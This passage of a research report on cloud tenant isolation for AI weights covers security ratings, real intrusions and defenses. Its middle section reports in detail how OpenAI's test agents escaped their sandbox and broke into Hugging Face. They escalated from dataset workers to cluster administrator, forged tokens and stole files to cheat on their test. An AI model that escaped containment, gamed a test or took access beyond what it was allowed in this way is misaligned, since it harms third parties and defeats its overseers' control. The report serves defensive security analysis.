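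The sample was also not random, because it included only providers that agreed to be tested, 25 of the 323 that SemiAnalysis tracks (about 8%). Providers with something to hide might have refused, and those that agreed had an incentive to prepare their clusters well, so the clusters that customers get could be worse than those tested. But at least one cluster had faults because the provider rushed to prepare it for the testers, and a paying customer might have received a better one.

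Hedgehog, which sells software for isolating networks, wrote in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that isolation on the host works only as long as nobody makes a mistake, and that "across 32 clusters SemiAnalysis found that somebody always does." The survey doesn't support "always", and some of the mistakes it found were in InfiniBand setups, where the failure was in network isolation rather than isolation on the host.

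SemiAnalysis has interests of its own. It sells data and consulting on the GPU cloud market, and the security article was a preview of its next ratings. When providers were slow or hostile, it told their customers and investors about the flaws. It says this led to a good outcome every time, though the providers may disagree. In 2025 its founder, Dylan Patel, and colleagues stated that payments from clients had no connection to the firm's ratings. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, reports that Patel has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the rated providers.

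This is a reason to trust the cases more than the title, but it doesn't suggest that the testers made the cases up. The cases are specific enough for the providers involved to recognise and dispute them.

At least one large customer has a similar impression. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work, according to Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*. Wendell wrote that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". He didn't name them or say how many he had evaluated, so his account is also an informed opinion that can't show how common the problem is.

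### ClusterMAX 3.0

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published on September 23, reviewed 77 providers and gave only 19 neoclouds a medal, from Bronze to Platinum. Nebius joined CoreWeave at Platinum, and Google Cloud joined Oracle at Gold. Azure fell to Silver and Crusoe to Bronze. Another 15 providers got a "Participation Ribbon", a new tier for those that do the bare minimum. Fluidstack, in which Patel has invested, moved to "Unavailable", which SemiAnalysis uses for services it cannot test.

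A ClusterMAX medal is a poor guide to how well a provider separates its tenants. Security is one of ten rating categories, which also include price, storage and support, and SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* says each provider is judged against its peers. Nebius was promoted partly for its reliability. Scott reports that when the testers deliberately caused a fault in one of its racks, the system repaired itself in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. That is useful to a laboratory in the middle of a training run, but the test didn't measure who else can reach the weights. A customer who cares about isolation would learn more by asking SemiAnalysis or the provider for the security results alone.

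## Actual intrusions at providers

Real break-ins are better evidence of the damage a provider's mistakes can cause than security research is, because researchers who find a path between a provider's customers usually stop once they have shown that it works. Three break-ins are especially relevant to tenant isolation: one at Microsoft in 2023 and two at Hugging Face, in 2024 and 2026. The 2026 intrusion is by far the best documented, because the attackers were AI agents and both their owner and their victim published detailed reports.

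### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents reached the internet from their closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion into its systems was an attempt to cheat by stealing those solutions.

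Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it made the connection on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27, a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

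Hugging Face runs worker programs that open customers' datasets and make the contents available on its site. The agents found access keys that users had accidentally made public, including 14 in a single public dataset. They got in by using some of these keys to upload datasets designed to exploit two flaws in the worker programs.

The first flaw involved a file format that lets a dataset keep part of its data in a separate file. The agents' dataset named files on the worker, so the worker read them and returned their contents as if they were data. One of these files held the worker's passwords and keys. Hatagale (2026) notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could make a worker contact. This restriction had already blocked an attempt to reach the metadata service, but it did not cover files on the worker.

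The second flaw let the agents run their own code. The worker treated a field that should have held a number as a template, meaning text that can contain expressions for a program to evaluate. The agents put code in that field and, by OpenAI's count, ran it on 41 workers. They sent further commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and the compromised workers checked that dataset every five seconds.

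### From one worker to administrator rights

After that, the agents needed very few software flaws. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, they advanced mainly by using credentials and permissions that Hugging Face's systems were configured to accept.

The agents could now contact the metadata service from a worker's pod, and it gave them the identity of the machine running the pod. When one agent used that identity to ask for the cluster's secrets directly, Kubernetes denied the request. But when another agent used it to request credentials for other services on the cluster, Kubernetes issued them. One of these services was a storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods, which had permission to create new pods anywhere in the cluster.

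The agents used this permission to create a pod with full privileges and access to the host machine's files. Kubernetes can check a new pod's settings and reject dangerous ones before starting it (admission control), but Hugging Face had no rule against such a pod. The agents became root on the machine and spread to eleven machines in all. They also set up their pods to restart one another, so deleting the pods one by one would not have removed the agents.

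The agents then read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. One belonged to a connector, a program that gave Hugging Face's staff access to its clusters. Hugging Face had used the same connector credential for several clusters and had mistakenly put it in the group with unrestricted administrator rights. According to trackr.live, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second of each other. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that this happened less than three hours after they created the privileged pod.

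OpenAI gives a slightly smaller figure, with administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. The companies may define administrator access differently, since OpenAI also describes some of the access as read-only. They agree that about 13 hours passed between the first code running on a worker and control over parts of several clusters.

As with Cosmos DB, the shared credential was a worse mistake than the bugs that let the intruders in. Giving each cluster its own limited credential would have taken little effort and kept a break-in on one from spreading to others.

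### What the agents took

The agents also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them forge tokens that the services they targeted accepted as genuine. They used one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, an older hacking test from the university research group that also made the test OpenAI was using.

That was a cross-tenant theft, and it required no mistake by the user whose file the agents took.

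Hugging Face says in its timeline that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the two hacking tests. The company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications, and says the only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI says its agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

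The reports disagree about whether the agents changed any code. According to noze's summary of the timeline, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI says its agents modified a private repository, proposed the change and triggered an automatic build that contacted an outside address. OpenAI's version is probably more complete, because OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. trackr.live also says that the agents used their write access. Hugging Face may have looked only for changes that remained, and the agents' branch was gone by the end. Nobody reports that altered code reached users.

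According to Hatagale, the agents asked Hugging Face's cloud provider only to simulate destructive commands, and the provider's permission system refused every real change they attempted. At Modal, a cloud company, the agents took over a container that a customer had left open to the internet and used it as a base for the attack. They never got past that container, and Modal told OpenAI that Modal's own isolation had held.

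### An alert that reached nobody

Hugging Face's security software detected the attack while it was happening. It used AI to combine warnings from several systems, but ranked the result too low to page the on-call engineer. The attack peaked on Saturday, July 11, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

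The staff eventually cut the agents' network access and then had to work out what the agents had done. The first commercial AI models the staff tried refused to help because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own machines.

The agents had scrambled much of the data they stole. An ordinary search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face identified after working out the scrambling method. The agents had also left their own logs on the Modal container, and Hugging Face recovered some of them while stopping the attack. Hugging Face therefore had unusually good evidence for its account of the damage, which would have been much less complete if the agents had cleaned up the container.

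### The warnings from 2024

Almost every step had a precedent in the break-ins that Wiz published in 2024.

| Weakness | Where Wiz had found it | What OpenAI's agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' files could run code | Hugging Face | Took over dataset workers |
| Pods could contact the metadata service | Hugging Face | Took on the machine's identity |
| Poor checks on new pods' settings | SAP | Became root on eleven machines |
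| Stored secrets opened other systems | Hugging Face and SAP | Became cluster administrators and forged tokens |

The second row is the most awkward for Hugging Face, because Wiz had recommended a setting that keeps containers from reaching the metadata service, and Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had resolved all the issues Wiz reported. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods from contacting the service across the whole cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. Wiz had attacked the service that runs models, while OpenAI's agents attacked the one that processes datasets, so Hugging Face may have fixed the first and overlooked the second. If so, customers can infer little about a provider's other services from its statement that it has fixed a flaw.

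The intrusion showed more clearly than Wiz's reports how fast an intruder could move. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the agents tried something else. Hatagale counts 56 that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A human attacker could have found the same path, but would probably have taken longer and might have given up.

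### The Spaces secrets in 2024

Hugging Face had already suffered an intrusion in May 2024, about eight weeks after Wiz published its findings. It noticed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications, and the intruders may have read some customers' Spaces secrets, the keys and tokens that applications use to access other services. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported that cybercriminals had been able to get these secrets, though Hugging Face said only that it had "suspicions".

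Hugging Face brought in outside investigators and told law enforcement and data protection agencies. SC Magazine's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company also revoked the Hugging Face tokens among the secrets and emailed the affected users. Hugging Face stopped issuing tokens that belonged to an organization, whose users were hard to trace, and moved Spaces secrets into a dedicated key management service.

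Hugging Face could cancel its own tokens but not keys issued by other providers. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that the company had to urge users to reset any keys they kept in Spaces. For example, a customer whose application loaded files from Amazon's storage might have left an Amazon key there. As with SAP's stored cloud keys, a break-in at one provider could then have exposed files at another.

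When ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* covered the incident, neither the number of victims nor the cause was public. The timing suggests a possible link to a flaw Wiz had found, which let it read and overwrite other customers' Spaces containers. But Hugging Face had said that it fixed that flaw, and an intruder could also have used an employee's stolen password. The incident shows that somebody wanted customers' secrets at an AI platform, but it is poor evidence of how they got them.

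### Storm-0558: one stolen key and 22 organizations

The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's customers is the clearest case of a government-linked group using one provider secret against many tenants. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major security incidents, attributed the attack to a group called Storm-0558 in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board assessed that the group was affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

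When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a private key. Its email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox of the person named in the token. Storm-0558 had one of these private keys, so it could forge a token for anyone without needing their password or a second login step.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, so it should not have worked on organizations' email. But the email service did not properly check whether a token came from the system for personal accounts or the one for organizations, and it accepted both. Mollema later found a very similar mistake in Entra ID.

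The key was also past its planned retirement in 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys that year after a manual replacement caused a major outage, and it had no automatic warning that an old key was still in use.

Storm-0558 read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Many other victims did not have those logs and could not have found the intrusion themselves.

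The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Nobody has established how the group got the key. The Board says Microsoft considered 46 theories, including one that the attackers had a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a computer crashed, but six months later it admitted that it had never found such a file.

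Investigators found that the group had used the key only to read email. Wiz argued at the time that the group could also have used it to forge tokens for some of Microsoft's other applications, including ones that store files, but Microsoft called much of Wiz's analysis speculative. The Board's report describes spies interested in diplomats' mail and gives no sign that they looked for AI models.

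### How often attackers use these flaws

Attackers do exploit faults on the provider's side. Storm-0558 did, and criminals began using OMIGOD within days of its disclosure. But three intrusions are too few to show how common this is, and the 2026 case is hard to generalise from. The agents had no criminal purpose, and one of their models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Still, once the agents were on the internet, little of what they did required OpenAI's resources. The user keys were public, and Hugging Face's workers would process a hostile dataset from anyone with an account. Willison expects the best models, if unrestrained, to find an exploit whenever one exists, and criminals will presumably have models as capable as these before long.

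The public record probably leaves out some successful attacks. Microsoft learned about Storm-0558 from a customer, and Hugging Face's own alert went unread for a time. A quieter intruder might have escaped notice in either case. Providers also have reasons to disclose as little as they can, which may be why details of the Spaces incident are missing.

None of the three accounts mentions an escape from a virtual machine or a leak through a shared processor. The agents at Hugging Face became root on a machine because Kubernetes accepted a request to start a pod that gave them those rights. This fits the idea that attackers prefer stolen keys and careless permissions, which are easier to use than the attacks that win hacking contests. The accounts are weak evidence that nobody uses the harder attacks, since Google and AWS did not detect months of L1TF tests on their own servers. The reported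 intrusion at NHN Cloud, where malicious code was found on hypervisors, may be an exception.

### Whether anyone took model weights

There is no public evidence that intruders copied a model's weights in any of these cases. The evidence against copying is strongest for the 2026 intrusion, where both companies examined the agents' actions and Hugging Face found no effect on customers' models. It is much weaker for Spaces in 2024, where a stolen Hugging Face token could have let someone download the private models its owner could access. Hugging Face has not said whether anyone did so.

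In 2026, customers' models at Hugging Face may have been safe more because of what the agents were looking for than because of the company's defenses. The agents wanted material about their test and took private files connected with it from other people's accounts. Their forged tokens might also have opened private models, although trackr.live cautions that the tokens worked on the services the agents tried and might have failed elsewhere. A thief with the same access who wanted models would have had good reason to try.

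Size would have been a bigger obstacle to stealing a frontier model. The agents downloaded 731 MB, which is enough to hold a small model, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 GB, nearly 1,400 times as much. Hugging Face used its network logs to rule out bulk copying from the dataset server's database. A transfer that large would probably have stood out in the same logs, if someone had checked them before it finished.

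## What the public record can and cannot count

Several public catalogues list cross-tenant flaws that somebody found and chose to publish. Estimating how common these flaws are would also require knowing which cloud services researchers have searched and how thoroughly, including the searches that found nothing. The providers' logs would be needed to work out how often criminals exploit the flaws. Nobody has publicly compiled either kind of record, so neither question has a reliable answer.

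### Catalogues of cloud flaws

CVE numbers exist so that people who run a piece of software can check whether they have the fix for a flaw. This works less well for a cloud service, because the provider runs the only copy and customers usually have nothing to install. jericho.blog (2021) describes a long disagreement on CVE's board about cloud flaws. Some members wanted to cover them, either with ordinary CVE numbers or under a separate scheme, and others opposed covering them at all. The Open Security Foundation had tried a separate catalogue, Cloutage, in 2010, when it already lacked the volunteers to maintain its other databases.

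Wiz argued for a central catalogue in *Security industry call to action* and launched one in June 2022. According to TechTarget's *Wiz launches open database to track cloud vulnerabilities*, two Wiz researchers created it with Scott Piper, a security engineer at the payments company Block. Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database* says it grew out of Piper's own list of providers' mistakes. The database had about 70 entries at launch, according to SoS-VO's *New Vulnerability Database Catalogs Cloud Security Issues*. Anyone can propose an entry, but each one needs public references, so the database excludes flaws that only the provider knows about.

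No one seems to have published a count of the database's cross-tenant entries by provider and year. The total number of entries can't be used instead, because the database covers providers' security mistakes of every kind. Anyone making the count would also have to decide what counts as one flaw. ChaosDB was a chain of several weaknesses under one name, while Tenable counted nine flaws in Google's Looker Studio. Conference Intel's *When One Vulnerability Cascades Across Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of a talk by two AWS employees, mentions a case that involved 50 services, which could add either one or 50 to AWS's total depending on the rule used.

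Other catalogues are less useful here. One listed on Ecosyste.ms was last updated in May 2023. Datadog's *Cloud Security Atlas* includes customer-side weaknesses, such as AWS servers that don't require the safer version of the metadata service.

### The flaw without a number

Wiz complains on the database's page that providers rarely issue CVE numbers for mistakes in their own services. The Entra ID actor token flaw of 2025 and both Apigee flaws do have numbers. But CosmosEscape has none, according to Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk*.

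Microsoft did issue a CVE number for a different Cosmos DB flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64675* describes a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script in someone else's browser, and tags the service as one that only the provider hosts. Someone searching CVE for Cosmos DB could therefore find this flaw and miss the one that exposed every database on the service.

CosmosEscape's lack of a CVE number also affects counts of attacks. Many studies measure exploitation using CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws by CVE number. Even if criminals had used CosmosEscape, the catalogue would probably not list it.

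### Where researchers look

A few firms found most of the best-known flaws. Wiz found ChaosDB, OMIGOD, AttachMe and CosmosEscape, and the 2024 flaws at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. Much of what outsiders know about Google's flaws comes from Tenable and Amiad of Focal Security. If one of these teams started studying a different provider, the public record could change a great deal even if no cloud became safer or more dangerous.

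Wiz was well placed to find flaws in Azure. ITPro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases* noted in 2021 that Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, had held the same job in Microsoft's Cloud Security Group. Now that Wiz belongs to Google's parent company, it also has a commercial reason to publicise Azure's flaws. Azure's long list of published flaws is therefore poor evidence that Azure is worse than its rivals, though it may still reflect real weaknesses.

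Money also affects where researchers look. Nanos and colleagues found that AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle all publish what outsiders may test, how they grade severity, and "safe-harbor" terms that protect researchers who follow the rules. Azure and Google also offer six-figure bounties and run live hacking events with prize pools above $100,000. Nanos and colleagues write that AWS and Oracle "have decided to cheap out". AWS's shorter list of published flaws could therefore be due partly to better design, as its defense against L1TF Reloaded suggests, and to smaller rewards.

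Among hardware suppliers, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel publish security bulletins and pay for vulnerability reports. Nanos and colleagues criticise AMD for denying a researcher $10,000 by changing its rules after the fact, and for requesting 124 days of secrecy when 90 is standard. Dell and Supermicro publish advisories about their servers' firmware but don't pay for reports. NVIDIA also tells members of an "embargo" program about flaws before the public so that they can prepare patches, and Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join.

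Almost no neocloud pays for vulnerability reports, so one with no published flaws may be untested. *AI Code Sandboxes* faced the same problem with libkrun, an engine it examined that had no published CVEs, and sensibly left it out of the ranking of vulnerability histories instead of putting it first.

### How long customers were exposed

| Flaw | Open since | Reported | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
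| ChaosDB | Perhaps 2019; on by default from February 2021 | August 12, 2021 | Notebooks off by August 14, 2021; stolen keys worked until customers replaced them | August 26, 2021 |
| OMIGOD | Unknown | June 2021 | Patch on September 8, 2021; Azure's own updates done by September 30 | September 14, 2021 |
| AttachMe | Unknown | June 9, 2022 | June 10, 2022 | September 2022 |
| CosMiss | August 12, 2022 | October 4, 2022 | October 6, 2022 | November 2022 |
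| SAP AI Core | Unknown | January 25, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | July 17, 2024 |
| NVIDIA toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) | Unknown | September 1, 2024 | September 26, 2024; completed February 2025 | September 2024 |
| NVIDIAScape | Unknown | May 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Entra ID actor tokens | Unknown | July 14, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | September 2025 |
| CosmosEscape | Unknown | November 20, 2025 | Way in closed November 22, 2025; master key gone July 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
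| PwnEscape | Unknown | August 2026 (found) | Patches out by October 2026 | October 3, 2026; details October 15 |

The second column matters most to a customer worried about criminals, but it is nearly empty. CosMiss is the exception because Microsoft traced the flaw to a particular change and could say that it had lasted 55 days. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* reported that the ChaosDB flaw might date from the introduction of notebooks in 2019. An attacker could have had about six months to use it against accounts in general, or more than a year and a half against customers who already had notebooks.

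For open-source software, such as Linux or NVIDIA's toolkit, anyone can search the code's history for the change that introduced a flaw, but that history doesn't show when a particular cloud started running the faulty version. For a service like Cosmos DB, only the provider has the code's history.

Providers often fix these flaws within days of a researcher's report, but that time doesn't include how long customers were exposed before the report. Without knowing when the exposure began, nobody can work out how many attacks to expect per month of exposure, even for a flaw whose attacks are all known.

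### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

When a provider announces one of these flaws, it usually adds that it found no evidence of exploitation. How much this should reassure a customer depends on how likely the provider was to notice an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals used a flaw before the fix. If the provider's review would have caught such an attack nine times out of ten, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 1%. If the review would have caught it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. The provider's public statement could be identical in both cases. In general, if the starting estimate is p and the chance of detection is d, the estimate after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

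Microsoft's statement about CosMiss is among the most informative because the company's search covered the entire period the flaw existed, and mass guessing would have been easy to notice.

Microsoft's statement about CosmosEscape is harder to judge. Microsoft told Wiz that an extensive review of access logs found no unauthorized activity apart from the researchers' tests. It also made the broader claim that "no customer data was accessed". The logs can support that claim only if they go back to when the flaw began and would show someone using a stolen key. Microsoft has not said when the flaw began or what period it reviewed. It also tested Cosmos DB for similar ways in and found none, which is reassuring about the service now but doesn't show what happened before November 2025.

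Microsoft's statement about the Entra ID actor tokens is very weak evidence on whether anyone read data, because reading left no log entry. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* points out that many flaws on the provider's side are invisible to the victim, because the only record, if one exists, is in the attacker's account. The provider can search that account, but the victim can't.

Some attacks leave almost no evidence, even for an investigator with access to the whole machine. E2B, which sells microVM sandboxes and so benefits from reports of container flaws, describes a Linux flaw called Copy Fail that lets code in one container alter a program in memory shared by every container on the host. The copy on disk doesn't change, so examining the disk afterwards would show only the original program.

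The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database can rate flaws with a severity score called the Piercing Index. After the actor token flaw, labyrinthinesecurity's *Piercing index update (PI 1.6.1)* added a question about whether the provider's logs can reveal abuse. The answer is worth 1, 1.05 or 1.1, presumably as a multiplier. The default of 1 means that the provider can identify every customer who might be affected. Older flaws therefore count as fully detectable until someone revises their scores, which is probably too generous for many of them.

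Exploitation rates for software in general don't carry over to cloud services. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a group of large US firms that includes AWS, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Before April 2026, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' published flaws within a month of disclosure. But a cloud provider has normally fixed a flaw in its own service before anyone publishes it, so any attacks would have come earlier, and the evidence would be in the provider's private logs.

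### Whether AI is finding more flaws

Wiz used its AI tool, Atlas, to help find CosmosEscape, and Yibelo and his colleagues used an automated research system called Omega-Pwn to find PwnEscape. Both companies have an interest in crediting their AI tools, and both had skilled people who might have found the flaws without them. Still, three days is a short time to find a flaw as serious as PwnEscape.

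In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues looked for a wider effect of AI bug-hunting and mostly didn't find one. Quarterly CVE counts had not clearly risen for NVIDIA's GPU driver, its CUDA programming platform, PyTorch, Kubernetes or Docker, and the result for Linux was mixed. Counts did rise significantly among members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Nanos and colleagues caution that members have a reason to advertise how many bugs they fix. Counts also rose for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, but they think heavier use and faster code changes are a simpler explanation than AI bug-hunting.

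They also suggest that CVE counts may no longer measure discovery well. A new model is usually released to everyone at once, so a researcher who finds a bug with it has to assume that others have found it too. Getting a CVE number takes at least a week, and reviewers have more reports than they can handle, so some finders may see no point in requesting one. This is plausible, but Nanos and colleagues checked whether engineers were simply fixing code without disclosing the bugs and found little sign of it.

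Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 3,009 new CVE records across all software in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026, nearly six times as many. The rise was well under way when Nanos and colleagues wrote, with 9,756 records in July 2026, up from 3,725 a year earlier, so their result seems to hold for the products they picked but not for software as a whole. Epoch AI warns that organizations differ in what they report. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that six organizations accounted for two thirds of the increase, but also that it extended to every class of flaw. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, though most records name no tool.

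Reports to AWS have also grown, by 200% according to Conference Intel's summary, partly because of AI tools, and 31% of reports are valid. If that share applies to the higher volume, AWS probably gets more valid reports than before, because the number would have fallen only if over 93% of the earlier reports were valid.

AI is therefore very probably speeding up the discovery of software flaws. It is harder to tell whether it is doing the same for cross-tenant flaws, and Mosk's results suggest that published counts could even fall while discoveries rise. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms without it. But outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. AWS, Google and Microsoft all had early access. If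 their own staff find a flaw in a hosted service, they can fix it without telling anyone, whereas Wiz or Tenable would have published it. A drop in published cross-tenant flaws could therefore mean that the clouds had become safer, or only that fewer outsiders were looking.

Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attackers have become faster. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. That measurement covers only flaws with CVE numbers, so it would have missed an attack on Cosmos DB through CosmosEscape.

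## Which protections for model weights would have held

A laboratory can use published flaws to check which protections would have stopped the attacks that researchers have described, but not to work out how likely a cross-tenant attack is. The table below tests six protections against eight flaws from earlier sections. Each entry assumes that the laboratory had put its weights where the flaw could expose them and had added only that one protection to an ordinary set-up.

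"Stopped" means an attacker would have needed a second flaw to read the weights. "Limited" means the protection would have helped only in some arrangements or for some copies of the weights. The marks are judgments based on the published accounts, because nobody has rerun these attacks against each protection.

| Flaw | Separate account | Private networking | Virtual machine around each container | Dedicated or bare-metal host | Encryption with keys held elsewhere | Confidential computing |
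|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosEscape (Azure database) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| AttachMe (Oracle disks) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Limited |
| Actor tokens (Microsoft's directory) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Limited | Limited |
| SAP AI Core (stored cloud keys) | Limited | Limited | Not stopped | Not stopped | Limited | Not stopped |
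| NVIDIAScape (container escape) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Limited |
| PwnEscape (leak of host memory) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| L1TF Reloaded (processor leak) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Altered network card (possible, not demonstrated) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Limited | Not stopped | Limited | Limited |

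### Accounts, private networks and separate machines

Keeping weights in a separate account is a poor protection against cross-tenant flaws, because every victim already has an account separate from the attacker's. It helps a little against the SAP flaw, which exposed the keys that customers had given SAP to their accounts at other providers. If a laboratory had given SAP the key to an account containing only training data, and kept its weights in another account, the stolen key would not have given access to the weights.

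Private networking would also have failed. In CosmosEscape, the researchers took over the gateway that enforced the network rules. In AttachMe, the attacker connected the victim's disk through Oracle's control plane, without going through the victim's network.

The mark for actor tokens is debatable. A private network might have blocked the attacker's first attempt to download the weights, but an attacker posing as a Global Administrator could have taken control of the network settings and given themselves access without a second flaw. In the SAP case, AWS could have rejected a stolen key used from an unfamiliar network, but the attacker was already inside SAP's network, which the customer had to allow.

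A virtual machine around each container would have stopped NVIDIAScape, because the escaped code would have reached only the attacker's own virtual machine. This setup also protects against flaws in the Linux kernel that containers otherwise share, such as Copy Fail. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail* describes a 732-byte script that exploits this flaw to gain root on almost any Linux system released since 2017. Srnka says in the article that E2B's microVMs were safe, which is believable because each has its own kernel.

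This works only if the provider keeps shared credentials out of the virtual machine. The Cosmos DB gateway needed its master key to work, so an attacker confined to the gateway's virtual machine would still have had the key. Wiz's researchers recommend a tight boundary around each tenant's environment, with as few resources as possible inside it. That would probably have stopped CosmosEscape, but it requires redesigning the service, which a customer can't do.

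Dedicated hosts would have stopped three of the eight flaws, more than any other protection in the table. In all three, the attacker had to share a machine with the victim. This was true of PwnEscape even though it worked on bare-metal servers, because Vercel had rented those servers whole and then divided them among its own customers.

The altered network card mainly threatens bare-metal servers, since a provider's hypervisor would normally keep tenants away from the card. Virtual machines are still rated only "limited" because an earlier customer might have rented the same server without a hypervisor and altered the card.

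### Keys held outside the provider's service

A laboratory can encrypt its weights before uploading them and keep the key on its own equipment or with another company. An attacker exploiting CosmosEscape or AttachMe would then have got a file they couldn't read, though they could still have deleted it. For AttachMe, this assumes the laboratory had not left the key on the same disk.

A GPU needs the decrypted weights, so some machine has to receive the key. An attacker with an actor token could have taken over a machine that was allowed to fetch the key. PwnEscape and L1TF Reloaded read memory, where the weights or the key may already be readable. NVIDIAScape exposed both files and memory, so encryption would have protected models stored on the host but not those running there.

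Dedicated hosts and keys held outside the provider would together have stopped five of the eight flaws. The other three involve a forged identity, a key the customer had given to another company, and hardware that a previous tenant might have altered. Confidential computing helps with some of these three by controlling which machines and software can obtain the key.

### How confidential computing works

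Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it, even from the provider that owns the machine. On a CPU, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that it doesn't share with the hypervisor. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read the protected memory only in encrypted form. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

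Encrypted memory isn't enough on its own, because a dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was protected. The customer therefore checks the machine through a process called attestation:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor "measures" its software by calculating a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a private key that the manufacturer's certificates vouch for.
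3. The laboratory's key server, which the cloud provider should not control, checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved one.
4. If they match, the key server sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs can provide this protection only when they work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its protected memory. The GPU also produces its own attestation report, so the laboratory has to check both devices before releasing the key.

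*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that even NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) for memory isolation and code checks.

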